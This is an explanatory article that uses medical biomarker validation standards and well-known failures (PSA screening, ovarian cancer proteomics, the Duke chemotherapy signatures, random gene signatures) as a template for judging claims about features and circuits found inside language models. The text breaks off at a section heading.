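# Biomarker validation standards as a template for validating interpretability claims

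## What is a biomarker, and what do interpretability researchers claim to find?

Biomarker validation means showing that a biological measurement, such as the level of a protein in the blood, indicates the disease or other condition that its discoverers say it does. Medical researchers have announced thousands of candidate markers, but most failed when other groups retested them. Researchers responded by setting out a sequence of stages that a marker has to pass before doctors rely on it. Interpretability, a much younger field, studies what happens inside artificial neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots. Its researchers typically claim that some internal quantity marks a property of the text or produces a behaviour, which is similar in form to a claim about a biomarker. If the two kinds of claim are enough alike, medicine's standards could serve as a template for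 validating claims about networks.

### A blood test as the example

In *The BEST Resource* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a biomarker as a characteristic measured as an indicator of normal biology, a disease process, or the response to an exposure or treatment. It can be a molecule, a pattern in a tissue sample, a finding on a scan or a reading such as blood pressure. The definition explicitly excludes measures of how a patient feels, functions or survives. Those are the outcomes doctors ultimately want to improve, and a biomarker is at best a sign of them.

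Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a familiar example. The prostate releases this protein into the blood, and a high level raises the suspicion of cancer. But PSA reflects a more general process than cancer itself, as Pepe, Etzioni and colleagues note in *Phases of Biomarker Development for Early Detection of Cancer*. By 2005, three quarters of American men over 50 had taken a PSA test.

To find out how well it works, Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, in *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, used the placebo group of a large prevention trial. The men were healthy, aged 55 or more, and had entered with a PSA of 3.0 nanograms per millilitre or less. After seven years the trial recommended a biopsy to every man without a cancer diagnosis, whatever his PSA, so the researchers could also count the cancers that the blood test had missed. Of the 5,587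 men who had a biopsy, 1,225 had cancer. A reader responding to the BMJ's *Study highlights insensitivity of PSA screening* (2005) set out the published counts by PSA level, and adding up the levels above 4.0 gives this table:

| | Biopsy found cancer | Biopsy found no cancer |
|---|---|---|
| PSA above 4.0 | 251 | 270 |
| PSA 4.0 or below | 974 | 4,092 |
| All men | 1,225 | 4,362 |

The true-positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of men with cancer whom the test flags, here 251 of 1,225, or 20.5%. The false-positive rate is the share of men without cancer whom it flags, here 270 of 4,362, or 6.2%. Specificity is 100% minus the false-positive rate, here 93.8%. Lowering the cutoff to 2.0 raises the true-positive rate to 52.6% but also raises the false-positive rate to 27.5%. At a cutoff of about 1.1, the two rates are 83.4% and 61.1%.

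Each cutoff gives a false-positive rate and a true-positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical axis. A worthless marker's curve follows the diagonal, while a perfect marker's curve runs up the left edge and along the top. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen man with cancer has a higher PSA than a randomly chosen man without it. A marker no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5. PSA had an AUC of 0.678 for cancer of any kind and 0.827 for the most aggressive grades, so an AUC means little without the condition and population it refers to. The AUC can also mislead slightly because it covers the whole curve. Pepe and colleagues point out that screening depends on the left-hand end, where false positives are few, because even a small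 false-positive rate sends many healthy people for further tests.

### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers to predict the next token. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 activations per token at each layer. Those 2,304 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 2,304 dimensions. A direction in that space gives each number a weight, and adding up the weighted numbers produces a single reading, much as a laboratory reduces a blood sample to one concentration. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that researchers claim the model represents, usually as a direction of this kind.

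Sentiment is a good running example because, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) ran nearly every test the field has on one such direction. They wrote short film reviews from a template, filled with either approving or disapproving words, and recorded the activations at the adjectives. The simplest of their five methods for finding the direction subtracts the average activation for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. Another trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property from the activations, and uses its learned weights as the direction. The five directions were very similar, with cosine similarities (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) between 0.73 and 0.99, while a random direction scored below 0.03 against any of them.

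Tigges and colleagues started from a concept and went looking for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works from the other end: it learns a long dictionary of directions without any labels, and researchers then ask what each entry stands for. The motive is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving each a direction of its own and using only a few at a time. An SAE therefore rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few dictionary directions d:

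x ≈ x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

Here b is a constant offset, and an encoder computes the coefficients f from x, none of them negative and most of them zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, penalises every active direction, and λ sets its weight. Some newer designs drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients. The dictionaries are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 entries on Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 on the larger Llama-3-8B.

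Each dictionary entry is a latent, which is only a candidate for being a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) defines a latent as something the SAE has learned, as opposed to a feature of the data, and gives a simple example in which the two differ. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six latents can cover them, but describing a blue square then takes two active latents. A larger SAE can give each of the nine combinations its own latent, so that only one needs to be active. This lowers the sparsity penalty, so the dictionary ends up with an entry for "blue square" and perhaps none for "blue".

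Latents also have no names at first. A person or, more usually now, another language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and writes a description. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined the top 128 latents for each of many labelled datasets and kept the one that best predicted the label. The best latent for identifying headlines from Barack Obama's presidency had an AUC of 0.782, better than PSA for prostate cancer, but it responds to strings of numbers. The best latent for Italian places had an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

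A circuit is a larger kind of finding. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) treats a network as a graph of components joined by the paths along which information flows, and a circuit as the part of that graph hypothesised to carry out a particular behaviour. Tigges and colleagues described a circuit for the template reviews, made up of nine attention heads (components that copy information from one token to another) in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Some heads copy the sentiment of the adjective and the verb to the last occurrence of "movie". Others copy it from all three words to the position where the model predicts the verdict.

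Researchers test such explanations by intervening, which means deliberately changing activations and observing the output. They have three main ways of doing this.

Ablation removes part of a model's internal activity by setting it to zero or to its average value. Tigges and colleagues tested Pythia-2.8b, an open research model, on real film reviews it had classified correctly. When they ablated the sentiment direction at every token and layer, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

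To patch a model, a researcher runs it on two inputs, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible", copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. In the smaller Pythia-1.4b, swapping only the activation's component along the best sentiment direction reversed the model's answer on 53.5% of real reviews, compared with 0.6% for a random direction.

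Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it writes. Tigges and colleagues started from a glowing review and steered the model increasingly strongly toward the negative end of the sentiment direction. The continuations gradually became more negative while staying mostly coherent. They were cautious about relying on this result alone because steering can push activations outside the range the model normally produces.

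### Four strengths of claim

"The model has a sentiment direction" can mean at least four things, and evidence that suffices for one may not support another.

The weakest claim is that the activation correlates with the concept. Tigges and colleagues sampled words from web text across the whole range of readings and had GPT-4 label them. Words at one end were mostly negative, those at the other end were mostly positive, and those in the middle were neutral. A stronger claim is that the concept can be decoded, meaning that a fixed rule recovers the label in new cases at a stated error rate. Using only the extreme 0.1% of readings at each end, their five directions sorted words correctly 78% to 89% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge and only a cursory human check of its labels. PSA's ROC curve supports this second kind of claim, and people can use PSA without believing that it causes cancer.

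The third claim is that the component affects the output, and establishing it requires an intervention. The fourth is that the component is how the network does the task. Researchers make this claim when they present a circuit diagram, and it is much harder to establish. When Tigges and colleagues patched the inputs to their nine-head circuit along the sentiment direction alone, 58.3% of predictions flipped. Patching everything at the same positions flipped 97%, so the direction accounts for much of the effect, but not all of it. Tigges and colleagues say that they have probably missed some of the circuitry, and that their single direction may be a blend of several more specific ones.

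Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such claims using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual (what would have happened in this case had something been different). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. In their example, a successful probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, and a successful intervention supports the claim that changing the layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. Neither shows that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism. The first two strengths above are both on the lowest rung, and Joshi and colleagues complain that papers often report evidence from that rung as if it came from a higher one.

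The sentiment study shows that good decoding does not guarantee much control over a model's answers. The probe's direction was the best of the five at classifying words in GPT-2 small, at 89%. In Pythia-1.4b, patching along the direction found by the same method reversed only 16.8% of verdicts on real reviews. A direction tuned so that patching along it changes the answer reversed 53.5%. The comparison is loose because the decoding and patching results come from different models.

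Correlational and causal evidence sometimes agree. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for 171 emotion words from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64. Activation along the "blissful" direction correlated with how highly the model ranked an activity (r = 0.71). Steering with that direction raised the ranking by 212 points on a chess-style rating scale, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. These results are good evidence for the first and third claims but leave the fourth open.

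### Overfitting and multiple comparisons

A model overfits when it matches the data it was built from very well but new data badly, because it has learned chance features of the sample along with any real pattern. The risk grows with the number of adjustable parameters per example. A linear probe on GPT-2 small has 768 weights. With fewer than 768 examples, it can nearly always separate them perfectly however they are labelled, even by coin toss. Tigges and colleagues trained on 55 adjectives, so a perfect fit to those 55 would not have supported their claim. Their evidence comes mainly from the 30 adjectives they held back and from real reviews. Medical researchers run the same risk when they combine several markers into a panel. According to *A Practical Roadmap for Clinical Translation of Metabolic Biomarkers*, the risk is greatest in studies that use one dataset to select the markers,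 tune the formula and measure its performance.

Multiple comparisons can produce false positives even when each test is simple. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time. At that threshold, about 500 of 10,000 irrelevant proteins will pass. *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery* distinguishes this problem, which comes from running many tests, from overfitting, which comes from using too flexible a model, though both lead to markers that fail to validate. A stricter threshold reduces false positives from multiple comparisons but does not fix a formula already fitted to noise.

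Both problems come from how the two fields search. A study of proteins or genes may measure thousands or even millions of quantities in a modest number of patients, and a researcher searching the tens of thousands of latents in an SAE may have only a few hundred labelled sentences. Pepe and colleagues describe a simple way to pick markers for further study by ranking all the candidates by AUC and taking the top of the list. The search for the best latent among 128 followed much the same procedure. In each case the researcher chooses the finding after looking at the data, so the top candidate's score on those data reflects both its real performance and luck.

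## Why did so many published biomarkers fail?

Few proposed cancer markers reach patients. In *Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics*, Füzéry, Levin and colleagues (2013) listed 23 protein markers for cancer that doctors were using with FDA approval or clearance. The oldest dated from 1976, and only ten had arrived since the start of 2002. The list has no count of failed candidates, so it gives no success rate, but they describe a striking gap between the effort spent on discovery and the number of markers in use.

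Some candidate biomarkers fail because they looked good only by chance in a large search. Using a stricter threshold to correct for multiple comparisons guards against this. But the best-documented failures had other causes, and most of those biomarkers would have passed the stricter threshold.

### A real association with the wrong explanation

Cancer researchers often argue in three steps. They study a mechanism in mice or cell cultures, find a set of genes (a signature) whose activity changes when the mechanism operates, and then show that the signature's activity in patients' tumours predicts survival. The third step is supposed to show that the mechanism matters in human cancer.

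Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested that step on data from 295 Dutch breast cancer patients. They first tried three signatures with no plausible link to cancer, derived from the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, the position of skin cells on the body, and the brains of mice that had lost fights. All three predicted survival. They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 gene sets of the same size, drawn at random from the genome. Twenty-eight of the 47 did not beat 95% of their random sets, which is the usual standard, and 11 did worse than the median random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes predicted survival at p < 0.05.

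The random sets serve as a null model, a comparison known to lack the claimed effect, which researchers analyse in the same way as the real candidate. An ordinary significance test assumes that a meaningless signature would be unrelated to survival. That assumption is false in breast cancer, so a small p-value is no evidence for the mechanism.

The reason is largely cell proliferation, which doctors had used for decades to predict the course of breast cancer. Dividing cells switch on thousands of genes. Venet and colleagues built an index of proliferation from healthy tissue, using the 131 genes whose activity most closely followed that of PCNA, a protein involved in copying DNA. In the tumours, 58% of measured genes correlated with this index. When the researchers statistically removed the index from the data, most of the published signatures lost nearly all their predictive power. Removing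 a version of the index shuffled among the patients had no such effect, so the loss was not caused by the procedure damaging the data. The more closely a signature followed the index, the better it predicted survival (R² = 0.9). Some earlier researchers had tried to rule out proliferation by deleting known cell-division genes from their signatures, but this did not work because too many other genes carry the same information.

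Correcting for multiple comparisons would have helped only a little. Of the individual genes, 26% predicted survival at p < 0.05, and 17% still did after a correction for having tested them all. Many random signatures would also pass the simplest correction, Bonferroni's, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For the 1,890 gene sets that Venet and colleagues took from a public database, the threshold would be about 0.000026, and 30% of random sets of the same sizes reached 0.00001. A correction removes associations that arise by chance, but these associations are real and were misinterpreted.

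Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus (2013), in *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, objected that a signature should be judged on several independent cohorts, because a random signature that does well in one cohort will fail in others. They retested the signature from defeated mice. Its hazard ratio (the death rate in the high-risk group divided by the rate in the low-risk group, so 1 means no difference) had been 2.4 in the Dutch patients, but was about 0.8, 1.1 and 1.2 in other cohorts.

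Venet and colleagues had in fact repeated their broader analysis on a second cohort of nearly 400 patients:

| | First cohort, overall survival | First cohort, survival without recurrence | Second cohort, overall survival | Second cohort, survival without relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene sets from the database that predicted outcome | 67% | 56% | 52% | 45% |
| Published breast cancer signatures that beat 95% of random sets | 40% | 35% | 29% | 31% |

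Meaningless associations were somewhat rarer in the second cohort, as the objection would suggest, but the published signatures did no better against random sets there. The retest by Liu and colleagues is also weaker than it looks, because it included only patients whose tumours overproduce the protein HER2. About half of such tumours lack oestrogen receptors, and proliferation predicts outcome mainly in tumours that have them, so a signature that works by tracking proliferation should do poorly in many of these patients.

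Liu and colleagues also objected that a biological signature specifies which direction predicts worse survival, while the random sets could count as successes in either direction. They estimated that this doubles the number of chance successes. But 77% of the random sets matched to the database predicted survival in the first cohort, and halving that still leaves about 38%, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. Liu and colleagues accept the comparison with random signatures, and recommend that fewer than 5% of them should do as well as a genuine one. They report that their own 17-gene signature ranked between second and twelfth against 1,000 random ones.

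Another reply, *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* (Saberi Ansar, Eslahchii and colleagues, 2019), used a different null model. It shuffled the outcomes among the patients instead of drawing random genes, and found that 40 of 48 published signatures beat the shuffled data. This confirms that the signatures are associated with outcome, which was never in dispute, but doesn't show whether they predict it better than arbitrary genes do.

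The signatures may still be useful to a doctor, as Venet and colleagues point out, because a marker can predict accurately without revealing anything about mechanism. As with the sentiment directions discussed earlier, the evidence still supports the claim that outcome can be decoded, but not the claim about what is being decoded. A researcher could make the same mistake with a language model by naming a direction after one concept when it tracks another that usually accompanies it. Interpretability researchers now make a similar random comparison by analysing networks with random weights.

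### Samples that were handled differently

Ovarian cancer is usually advanced by the time doctors find it, so a blood test for early disease would be valuable. Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues (2002) reported one with almost perfect accuracy. They used a form of mass spectrometry called SELDI-TOF, in which a laser knocks proteins off a coated chip and the instrument measures how long they take to reach a detector. Lighter proteins arrive sooner. Each blood sample produced about 15,200 readings, one for each ratio of mass to electric charge.

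A search algorithm then selected five readings that together separated 50 women with cancer from 50 without. There are more than 10¹⁸ ways to choose five readings out of 15,200, so overfitting was an obvious danger. To guard against it, the researchers tested the pattern on 116 more samples, with the diagnoses hidden from the operators. The pattern identified all 50 cancers, including 18 at the earliest stage, and correctly classified 63 of the 66 samples from women without cancer.

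The group also posted its data, along with data from two later experiments, so others could check the work. Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004), in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*, found signs that something other than cancer distinguished the samples. In the first experiment, the 16 samples from women with benign disease looked quite unlike the others but very similar to the samples in the second experiment, which had used a different type of chip. The laboratory had apparently changed its procedure partway through the first experiment.

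The third experiment covered 91 healthy women and 162 with cancer. Baggerly and colleagues could separate the two groups perfectly using just two readings, at mass-to-charge ratios of 2.79 and 245.2. Both lie in a region where the instrument records mostly noise, and no biological difference could explain a signal at 2.79. The most likely explanation is that the laboratory had processed the two groups' samples differently, which would make every other reading in that experiment suspect too.

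Patterns also failed to carry over between experiments. The five readings reported for the second experiment did not separate the women in the third, even though both experiments used the same type of chip. One reading correctly classified 238 of the 253 women in the third experiment but did not clearly separate the women in the second.

A multiple-comparison correction would not have revealed the problem. A t-value is the difference between two group averages divided by its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that difference. With 15,154 readings in the posted data, a t-value of about 5 in either direction is enough to survive a Bonferroni correction, and the reading at 245.2 had a t-value of −27. The masked test did not reveal the problem either, because a difference in handling that affects both halves of a dataset will look like a successful replication.

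The original group rejected the criticism, replying that it had mixed cases and controls at random on the chips, that the low readings might reflect real biology, and that another team had found 18 readings in the second experiment that separated cases from controls perfectly in the third. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007) answered each point in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*. The group had stated on its own website that it had not randomised the samples in the third experiment. Eighteen readings chosen at random also separated cases from controls almost perfectly in that experiment. A real cancer protein should shift in the same direction in both experiments, but 13 of the published 18 readings were higher in women with cancer in one experiment and lower in the other.

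The group later used a more precise instrument, but ran all the control samples before all the cancer samples, an order it said it had planned. A machine fault then mainly affected the later samples. Baggerly and colleagues argued that claims of perfect accuracy mean little when the order of the samples coincides with the diagnosis. They thought that randomising the order and keeping the operators blind to the diagnosis would avoid the problem, and did not blame the technology.

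A different test, OVA1, did come out of SELDI research. According to Füzéry and colleagues, its developers used SELDI to discover five proteins but could not make its measurements precise enough for clinical use. They switched to antibody tests for the same proteins, and the FDA cleared OVA1 in 2009. They could switch because they knew which proteins to measure. A test based on a pattern of unidentified peaks could not have been moved to another method in this way.

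### Data errors and an unlocked analysis

In 2006, Anil Potti and colleagues at Duke University announced a way to predict which chemotherapy drug would work for a patient. They took a standard panel of 60 cancer cell lines, picked those most sensitive and most resistant to a drug, and found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups. They then used a formula built from those genes to classify patients' tumours. By August 2009, 212 papers had cited the work. A later study using the method suggested that choosing between two treatments this way might have raised the response rate from 44% to 70%.

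Two statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, Baggerly and Coombes, were asked to examine the method by colleagues who wanted to use it. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) describes their attempt to reconstruct the analyses from the posted data. The Duke paper reported test results on 122 leukaemia patients, 23 of them sensitive to doxorubicin and 99 resistant. The dataset it cited also had 122 patients, but 94 were sensitive and 28 resistant, which suggested that someone had swapped the labels.

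The posted training data did have the labels reversed. One of the cell lines marked as sensitive was NCI/ADR-RES, in which "ADR-RES" stands for "adriamycin resistant", and adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin. In the test data, only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct. Fourteen appeared twice, six appeared three times, and four appeared four times. Some of the repeated samples carried contradictory labels, including one that was labeled sensitive once and resistant three times.

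A multiple-comparison correction does not detect swapped labels, because swapping them reverses the direction of an association without changing its strength. An otherwise accurate signature with swapped labels would recommend doxorubicin to the patients least likely to benefit.

Other mistakes were just as simple. In the published gene lists for two drugs, the entries were off by one row, so the lists named the wrong genes. The list for cisplatin also contained four genes that Baggerly and Coombes could not reproduce even after correcting the row error. The Duke group had cited these four genes to argue that the signature was biologically plausible, since some of them repair DNA and cisplatin works by damaging it.

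The tests were also never locked. Researchers lock a test by settling its measurements, formula and threshold before validation begins. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) concluded that the Duke group had not locked its formulas when it evaluated them. For example, the group had used one threshold for breast tumours and another for ovarian tumours without explaining how it chose either. Its main papers also did not state that the people calculating the predictions were unaware of how the patients had responded. Each unexplained choice lets researchers pick, even unintentionally, whatever makes the results look best.

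The statisticians began raising questions in November 2006, and the Duke group replied in print that its approach was "reproducible and robust". By April 2008 Duke was running three trials that used the tests to choose patients' chemotherapy. It suspended the breast cancer trial in October 2009 but restarted it four months later. The Institute of Medicine recounts that in July 2010 more than 30 statisticians and bioinformatics scientists wrote to the director of the National Cancer Institute. By then the trials had enrolled 127 of a planned 467 patients. Two trials ended in November 2010 and the third in February 2011. The Duke group retracted the 2006 paper in January 2011, stating that it could not reproduce crucial validation experiments.

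In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had engaged in research misconduct (Department of Health and Human Services, *Findings of Research Misconduct*, 2015). He neither admitted nor denied the findings. Coombes said that the changes always concerned which patients had responded to treatment, and always made the predictions look better than they were (quoted in The Cancer Letter, *ORI's Deal with Potti Doesn't Address The Role Duke Deans Played*, 2015). This makes the Duke case a poor guide to how often ordinary research goes wrong, but it is better evidence about how errors are detected. An independent group with the data and enough time could find the errors, but journal review and a published exchange of letters did not stop the trials.

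### Overfitting and unstable gene lists

Liu and colleagues demonstrated overfitting by having a computer search for the best possible signature in one group of patients with HER2-positive breast cancer. The search found signatures with hazard ratios above 20, which would be extraordinary for a real test, but the same signatures predicted nothing in other groups of patients.

Corrections for multiple testing are hard to apply when an algorithm repeatedly combines genes and keeps whatever works, because there is no clear count of tests as there is when a researcher tests 10,000 genes one at a time. The practical check is to test the result on data that played no part in the search.

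In pancreatic cancer, several groups had published gene signatures for predicting how long patients would survive, often on very little evidence. One group had assessed a 62-gene signature in only 27 patients. Another had proposed 171 genes but independently tested only three of them. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* (Haider, Wang and colleagues, 2014) compared the published gene sets and found essentially no overlap, although the sets ought to share some genes if each described the biology of the disease.

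Having too many usable genes can produce this result as easily as having too few. Venet and colleagues cite a 2005 breast cancer analysis by Ein-Dor and colleagues, in which 1,234 of 5,852 genes were associated with outcome at a false discovery rate below 10%. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported findings that are false, so most of the 1,234 associations should be genuine. But a signature may need only a few dozen genes. When hundreds are almost equally informative, chance differences between small groups of patients determine which genes rank highest, and two research teams can produce entirely different lists that predict about equally well.

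An FDR correction limits how many of the chosen genes have no association with outcome, but it does not ensure that another sample would lead to the same choice. An unstable list may still be useful for prediction, but it is weak evidence that these particular genes drive the disease.

Haider and colleagues also tested how easily random genes could yield a working signature. More than five million times, they drew 225 random genes and put them through the same training procedure as their own candidates. Of the resulting signatures, 1,138 predicted survival in each of three independent cohorts, but none did so in a fourth after a correction for multiple comparisons. This complicates the advice to rely on several cohorts, since success in three is less impressive when a signature is the best of millions of attempts. The results from the fourth cohort are inconclusive, however, because it had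 only 30 patients, none of whom had received chemotherapy after surgery, and the signature that Haider and colleagues proposed failed there too.

### Effects that shrink

Even a real marker usually looks better in the study that discovers it than in later ones, mainly because a top candidate's score is usually partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over to a new sample.

Suppose a marker's true effect is twice the standard error of the estimate. If the study were repeated many times, the estimates above 1.96 standard errors would count as significant at the usual threshold, and they would average about 2.8, nearly 40% above the true effect. If the marker is one of 10,000 candidates and the researcher applies a Bonferroni correction, the threshold rises to about 4.6. Only about one repetition in 200 would pass, and the passing estimates would average about 4.9, almost two and a half times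 the true effect. The correction greatly reduces the number of false findings, but it makes the weak true effects that pass look even stronger than they are.

Haider and colleagues' signature shows this kind of decline. They trained it on 70 patients and chose the version with the lowest error, which assigned 78% of them to the right risk group. In 246 new patients, it was right 65% of the time. It still predicted survival overall, with a hazard ratio of 2.06, and did about as well as the pathologist's grading of the tumour.

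Differences between patient groups can also change the size of an effect. The 47 breast cancer signatures that Venet and colleagues examined had a median hazard ratio of 3.8 for overall survival in the Dutch cohort, which the field used heavily. With a different cohort or a different measure of outcome, the median was below 2.5. The order of the signatures hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.97, so much of the drop probably reflects the patients and the outcome measured rather than individual signatures having been lucky in the Dutch cohort. Either way, a hazard ratio from a favourable cohort poorly predicts how the marker will perform elsewhere.

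### Cases chosen for convenience

A screening test for ovarian cancer has to work in healthy women, some of whom will develop the disease, but it is easier to collect blood from women who already have it than to follow thousands of healthy women until some do. In the study by Petricoin and colleagues, 44 of the 50 cancers used for training and 32 of the 50 in the masked test were past the earliest stage. The women with cancer were also about ten years older than the healthy controls. The study included benign cysts and early cancers, which made the comparison harder than many, but every woman in the cancer group had a tumour that doctors had already found.

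The mix of cases also distorts the figure that matters most to a patient, the positive predictive value, which is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease. Petricoin and colleagues reported 94%, from 50 true positives and three false ones. They presented their results as grounds for a study in the general population, not as a test ready for use. In the masked test, 43% of the women had cancer. If only one woman in 1,000 had it, and the test kept the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, testing 1,000 women would produce one true positive and about 45 false ones. The positive predictive value would then be about 2%.

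The Duke work relied on convenient cases in two ways. First, the researchers developed their formulas using only the cell lines most resistant and most sensitive to a drug, leaving out those in between. Another group applying the same method to the drug temozolomide used nine resistant and six sensitive lines out of the 60. Many patients fall between the extremes, so a formula that separates the extremes may do much worse on them. Second, the cisplatin test had reportedly passed validation on ovarian cancer cells and ovarian tumours, but it first guided treatment in a trial for advanced lung cancer. The Institute of Medicine found no reported attempt to validate it on lung tumours beforehand, and called that omission a critical flaw.

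## What stages must a biomarker pass before it is used?

Several of the failures above came from treating one early study as if it answered every question about a marker. In 2001 Pepe and colleagues proposed dividing biomarker research into five phases, much as drug developers already divided clinical trials into phases. They did so with the Early Detection Research Network (EDRN) in mind, which the US National Cancer Institute had set up to coordinate research on cancer screening tests. Each phase gives stronger evidence than the one before, and researchers generally need the earlier results to design the later studies.

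### Five phases for a screening test

In Phase 1, the exploratory phase, researchers compare tumours with other tissue to find which genes or proteins differ. They should take the tumours before treatment, which can alter a marker, and include a wide range of types and stages. Healthy tissue from the same patient makes a good control because it matches the tumour on age, sex and other traits that vary between people. The result is a ranked list of candidates, some of which will rank highly by chance, so Pepe and colleagues advise a confirmatory study on new tissue. They also suggest simulating the search on artificial data to see how many samples it takes to pick up a reasonable share of the promising markers. The usual sample-size formulas assume a test of one hypothesis and don't suit a search through thousands of candidates.

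Removing tissue is too invasive for a routine check, so in phase 2 researchers develop a test on something easier to collect, such as blood or urine. They ask whether it separates people with diagnosed cancer from people without cancer, and whether repeated tests agree within and between laboratories. Before looking at the data, they should set a minimum true-positive rate, TPR₀, and a maximum false-positive rate, FPR₀. The null hypothesis is that the marker fails on at least one of them:

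TPR ≤ TPR₀ or FPR ≥ FPR₀

A marker passes phase 2 if the data rule out unacceptably low accuracy. Passing does not show that the test can find cancer early, because doctors had already found the cancers in the study by other means. The ovarian cancer study by Petricoin and colleagues was essentially a phase 2 study.

Phase 3 uses stored blood that a research project collected from healthy volunteers years earlier. Some of the volunteers have since developed cancer, so researchers can measure the marker as it was before the diagnosis. In an example from Pepe and colleagues, with the threshold set to allow 5% false positives, PSA flagged roughly 80% of cancers at diagnosis, 60% two years earlier and 40% four years earlier.

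These figures look much better than the 20.5% found in the prevention trial described earlier, at a similar false-positive rate. Much of the gap is probably because the phase 3 study counted cancers that doctors had diagnosed in the ordinary way, while the prevention trial also counted cancers that PSA had missed. If a marker rises early enough, researchers use the phase 3 data to define a positive result, including the threshold and any formula that combines several markers.

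In phase 4, doctors screen people with the test and investigate those who test positive. This shows what kinds of tumour the test finds and whether they are still treatable. Researchers usually cannot measure the true-positive or false-positive rate at this stage, because it would be unethical to perform surgical biopsies on everyone who tests negative. They instead report the detection rate (the share of everyone screened who test positive and have cancer) and the false-referral rate (the share of everyone screened who test positive and do not have cancer). If the prevention trial had offered biopsies only to men with a PSA above 4.0, it would have reported a detection rate of 4.5% and a false-referral rate of 4.8%, and missed the other 974 cancers.

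In phase 5, researchers test whether screening reduces deaths. Ideally, they randomly assign people to be screened or not and compare the death rates. Screening can find cancer early and still do no good, for example because the available treatments do not work on the tumours it finds, or because many of those tumours would never have caused harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in deaths from the cancer, a trial has to continue until about 650 people have died of it.

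Pepe and colleagues did not intend every marker to go through all five phases in order. A protein first discovered in blood could start at phase 2, for instance. They did not specify how good a result must be for a marker to move to the next phase, and called for expert panels to set acceptable error rates for each cancer and each use.

### Verification and validation

Biomarker researchers also describe the work as a pipeline of discovery, verification, validation and proof of utility. People often confuse the middle two steps. Discovery instruments measure thousands of proteins at once, but often not very precisely. In verification, researchers remeasure a shortlist of candidates in more samples, using a more exact assay (a laboratory measurement procedure). This shows whether the differences seen in discovery were real or came from the instrument or from chance. In validation, researchers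 test the finished marker in an independent cohort, a group of people whose data were not used to find or tune it.

A marker can pass verification but fail validation. If the original patients were older than the controls, a more exact assay will confirm that a protein differs between the groups, even if the protein only reflects age.

Terminology varies between papers. In *Analytical Methods for Fluid Biomarkers in Alzheimer's Disease*, Agnello, Dominici and colleagues (2026) describe a typical sequence in which "shotgun" mass spectrometry breaks all the proteins in a sample into fragments and identifies as many as possible, and then a targeted method measures only the chosen candidates. They call the second step validation, although it is closer to verification as defined here.

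Three other terms describe what the evidence shows. Analytical validity is how accurately and repeatably a test measures what it is supposed to. Clinical validity is how well the measurement detects or predicts the condition in the people the test is intended for. Clinical utility is whether patients do better when doctors use the test than when they don't. Phase 2 covers analytical validity and starts on clinical validity, phases 3 and 4 continue with clinical validity, and phase 5 tests clinical utility.

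Older Alzheimer's tests show why analytical validity matters. Doctors measure the protein fragment amyloid-β42 in the fluid around the brain and spine, where a low level suggests the disease. In a quality-control programme that Agnello and colleagues cite, manual antibody tests for it had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) above 20%. When researchers in another study reanalysed samples, 26% of people changed between normal and abnormal on amyloid-β42, and 29% did on a form of the protein tau. Differences between batches of the test kit were a major cause. A test this inconsistent cannot diagnose people reliably, even if the protein closely tracks the disease.

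### Collecting samples before anyone knows the outcome

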